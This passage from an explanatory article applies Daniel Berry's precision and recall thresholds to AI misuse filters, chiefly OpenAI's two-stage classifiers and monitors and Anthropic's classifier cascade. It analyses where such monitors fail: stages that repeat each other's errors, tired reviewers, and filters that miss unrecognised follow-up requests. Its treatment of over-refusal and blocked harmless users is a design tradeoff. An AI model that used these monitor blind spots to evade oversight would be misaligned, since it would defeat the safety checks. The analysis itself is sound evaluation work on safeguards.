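|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 950 | 100,000 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 855 | 1,000 | 85.5% | 46% |
| Both stages, 30% of the first stage's false alarms remain | 855 | 30,000 | 85.5% | 2.8% |
| Both stages, errors overlap as much as possible | 900 | 100,000 | 90% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the second stage repeats every false alarm of the first, so precision doesn't improve. Recall is slightly higher than with independent errors, because the second stage would also have missed the harmful conversations that the first misses. Shared errors have little effect on recall here but can remove the entire gain in precision. To find out which row applies, developers have to test the second stage on conversations that the first has flagged.

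The effect is different when either of two safeguards can stop a harmful answer. Besides using the filter, OpenAI trains the main model to refuse. On a set of hard prompts, the model gave a safe response 88% of the time without the filter. If a monitor with 84% recall checked the other 12%, and its errors were independent of the model's, about 2% of the prompts would get a harmful answer. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* more cautiously describes the two safeguards as "moderately robust".

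This arrangement reduces misses but adds false alarms, because each safeguard can also refuse a harmless request. It works best when the two safeguards miss different harmful requests. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less correlated.

### Berry's minimum values

Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, argues in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (2026) that developers worry too much about low precision. He discusses tools that search large collections of documents for things such as defects in a software specification or court decisions relevant to a case. He assumes that the search is necessary, that finding everything is important, and that people will check whatever the tool returns.

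His minimum for recall is what people achieve without the tool. Experts each search a sample by hand, then agree on the correct answers. The average share of those answers that each expert found alone is the "humanly achievable recall". If this is 85% and a tool's recall is well below that, people should do the search themselves.

The minimum precision depends on how much checking people will tolerate. Berry uses a measure called selectivity, which is the share of the input that the tool returns:

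selectivity = base rate × recall / precision

Rearranging this gives the minimum:

minimum precision = base rate × recall / largest share that people will check

Suppose 10% of the items are relevant, the tool finds them all, and people are willing to check a fifth of the input. The minimum precision is then 10% / 20% = 50%. With other values, but still with perfect recall, it would be:

| Share people will check | 10% relevant | 5% relevant | 1% relevant |
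|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| A quarter | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| A tenth | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The rarer the relevant items, the lower a tool's precision can be while still saving work. At a base rate of 1%, a tool with 2% precision still halves the reading people must do. Checking an item the tool returns is also usually faster than examining one in the original documents, because the tool can display the relevant passages together.

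Many developers instead choose the tool with the highest F₁ score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. The general formula has a weight β, and a higher β makes recall more important:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Berry suggests setting β to one divided by the base rate, because that is how many items a person must examine on average to find a relevant one. He would raise β further if returned items are quicker to check. He also suspects that β should not be squared, because squaring it gives recall too much influence.

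His main example compares two tools at a base rate of 10%, so β is 10. Adding a useless tool that returns everything shows why the square matters.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Share to check | F₁ | F₁₀ | F₁₀ without the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 100% | 50% | 20% | 67% | 99% | 92% |
| Second tool | 90% | 70% | 13% | 79% | 90% | 88% |
| Returns everything | 100% | 10% | 100% | 18% | 92% | 55% |

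F₁ ranks the second tool highest, even though using that tool means missing a tenth of the relevant items to avoid checking another 7% of the input. Both weighted scores rank the first tool highest, as Berry recommends. But the standard F₁₀ ranks the useless tool above the second one. Berry's suggestion to remove the square is an improvement because it puts the useless tool last.

### Applying the minimums to a misuse filter

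If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, β would be 100,000. A filter that blocked every conversation would then get a standard weighted F score of 99.999%, so the score is useless for this purpose. Berry's β also reflects the work of finding a relevant item, not the harm of missing one, so if spelling mistakes and weapons requests were equally rare, searches for them would have the same β.

The formula for minimum precision works better, but it needs a realistic figure for the share of conversations that people will check. If reviewers were willing to read a fifth of all conversations, a precision of 0.005% would be enough, but a fifth of 100 million conversations is 20 million. Berry notes in an earlier article, *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, that total checking time matters when there are many cases. A doctor can spend as long as necessary on one patient's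 scan, but not on each of thousands of scans.

Suppose the company's reviewers can read 10,000 of the 100 million conversations, or 0.01%. At a recall of 95%, the minimum precision is 0.001% × 95% / 0.01% = 9.5%. The first stage alone, with a precision of 0.9%, would flag about ten times as many conversations as the reviewers can read. Two stages with independent errors would send them only 1,855 conversations, but if the second stage let through 30% of the first stage's false alarms, they would receive about 31,000.

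Human recall is a less convincing minimum for a misuse filter. No one can read 100 million conversations, so without a filter, a chatbot would either have less protection or refuse every question on the subject. A filter with lower recall than a person could still be much better than no filter, and matching a person's recall could still mean missing too many dangerous requests.

Comparing the monitor with people would still be informative. If the experts who labelled OpenAI's hard cases had first classified them independently, OpenAI could have compared their recall with the monitor's 84%. But OpenAI says that experts do not fully agree on dual-use research, so the result would depend on whose judgement counted as correct.

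### When an alarm blocks the user

Berry's argument depends on someone checking the output before it has any effect. He illustrates this with a program that looks for stop signs. Given 1,000 images, 200 of them with stop signs, it returns 400, of which 190 contain stop signs. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. That precision is acceptable for collecting training images because people can remove the 210 wrong ones, and checking 400 images is faster than searching 1,000.

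Berry says the same program would be unacceptable in a self-driving car, because there is no time to check its output and unnecessary stops could cause rear-end collisions. He therefore suggests that a program for a car should match people in precision as well as recall.

A misuse filter that blocks answers during a conversation is more like the car. OpenAI reviews some accounts after repeated alarms, sometimes using human reviewers. A review may save a biologist from losing her account, but it doesn't give her the answer the filter blocked. OpenAI also has an access programme for vetted life-science organisations, which should reduce false alarms for some of the people most likely to trigger them.

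Astra has a separate monitor for harmful actions that the user didn't ask for. When this monitor pauses the model, users of some products can inspect what happened and decide whether to continue. This is close to the checking Berry has in mind, and it works because the user wants to prevent the harm. A misuse filter can't rely on the user this way, because a malicious user would approve the harmful answer.

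Which metric to limit also depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm blocks one answer, the false alarm rate matters more, because it measures how often the filter obstructs harmless users. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter blocks an answer in one harmless conversation in 1,000, though the share would be far higher for someone who asks about viruses all day. If an alarm leads to a ban, precision matters more. At a precision of 0.9%, a company that banned everyone it flagged would be wrong about 99% of the time.

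### When reviewers tire

Even when people check every alarm, low precision can reduce recall. At 0.9% precision, reviewers read about 106 flagged conversations for each harmful one. Berry acknowledges that many false positives can discourage reviewers, and suggests reminding them how much longer a full manual search would take. This reminder probably won't encourage reviewers whose employer would never have attempted such a search.

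Berry also notes that checking nearly always removes some correct results. If tired reviewers dismissed a fifth of the harmful conversations that a filter flagged, its recall would fall from 95% to 76%. In his comparison of two search tools, the first would lose its advantage if its checkers missed more than 10% of the relevant items and the second tool's checkers missed none. A company could measure this loss by adding known harmful examples to the reviewers' queue.

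### The developers' reasons

OpenAI gives a different reason for accepting low precision. It says it puts safety first by catching as many dangerous interactions as possible, even though this will sometimes block safe uses. Its argument is that misses are worse than false alarms, while Berry also argues that false alarms are easy to check. OpenAI's reason still applies when nobody checks the alarms, but it doesn't establish how many blocked users are too many.

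Anthropic's reason for tolerating false alarms in the first stage is closer to Berry's, since a second classifier checks the alarms. This classifier doesn't get tired, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. Anthropic has tried to reduce refusals in the final decision because the earlier rate of 0.38% made the filter less practical. Berry makes a similar exception for search engines, where too many false positives drive customers away.

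OpenAI also argues that one harmful answer is less worrying because someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with several steps. This makes lower recall per request easier to accept and weakens the case for allowing many false alarms to raise it. But this holds only if the safeguards catch some of the later requests. If a filter misses one request because it doesn't recognise the subject as dangerous, it may miss the follow-up questions too.
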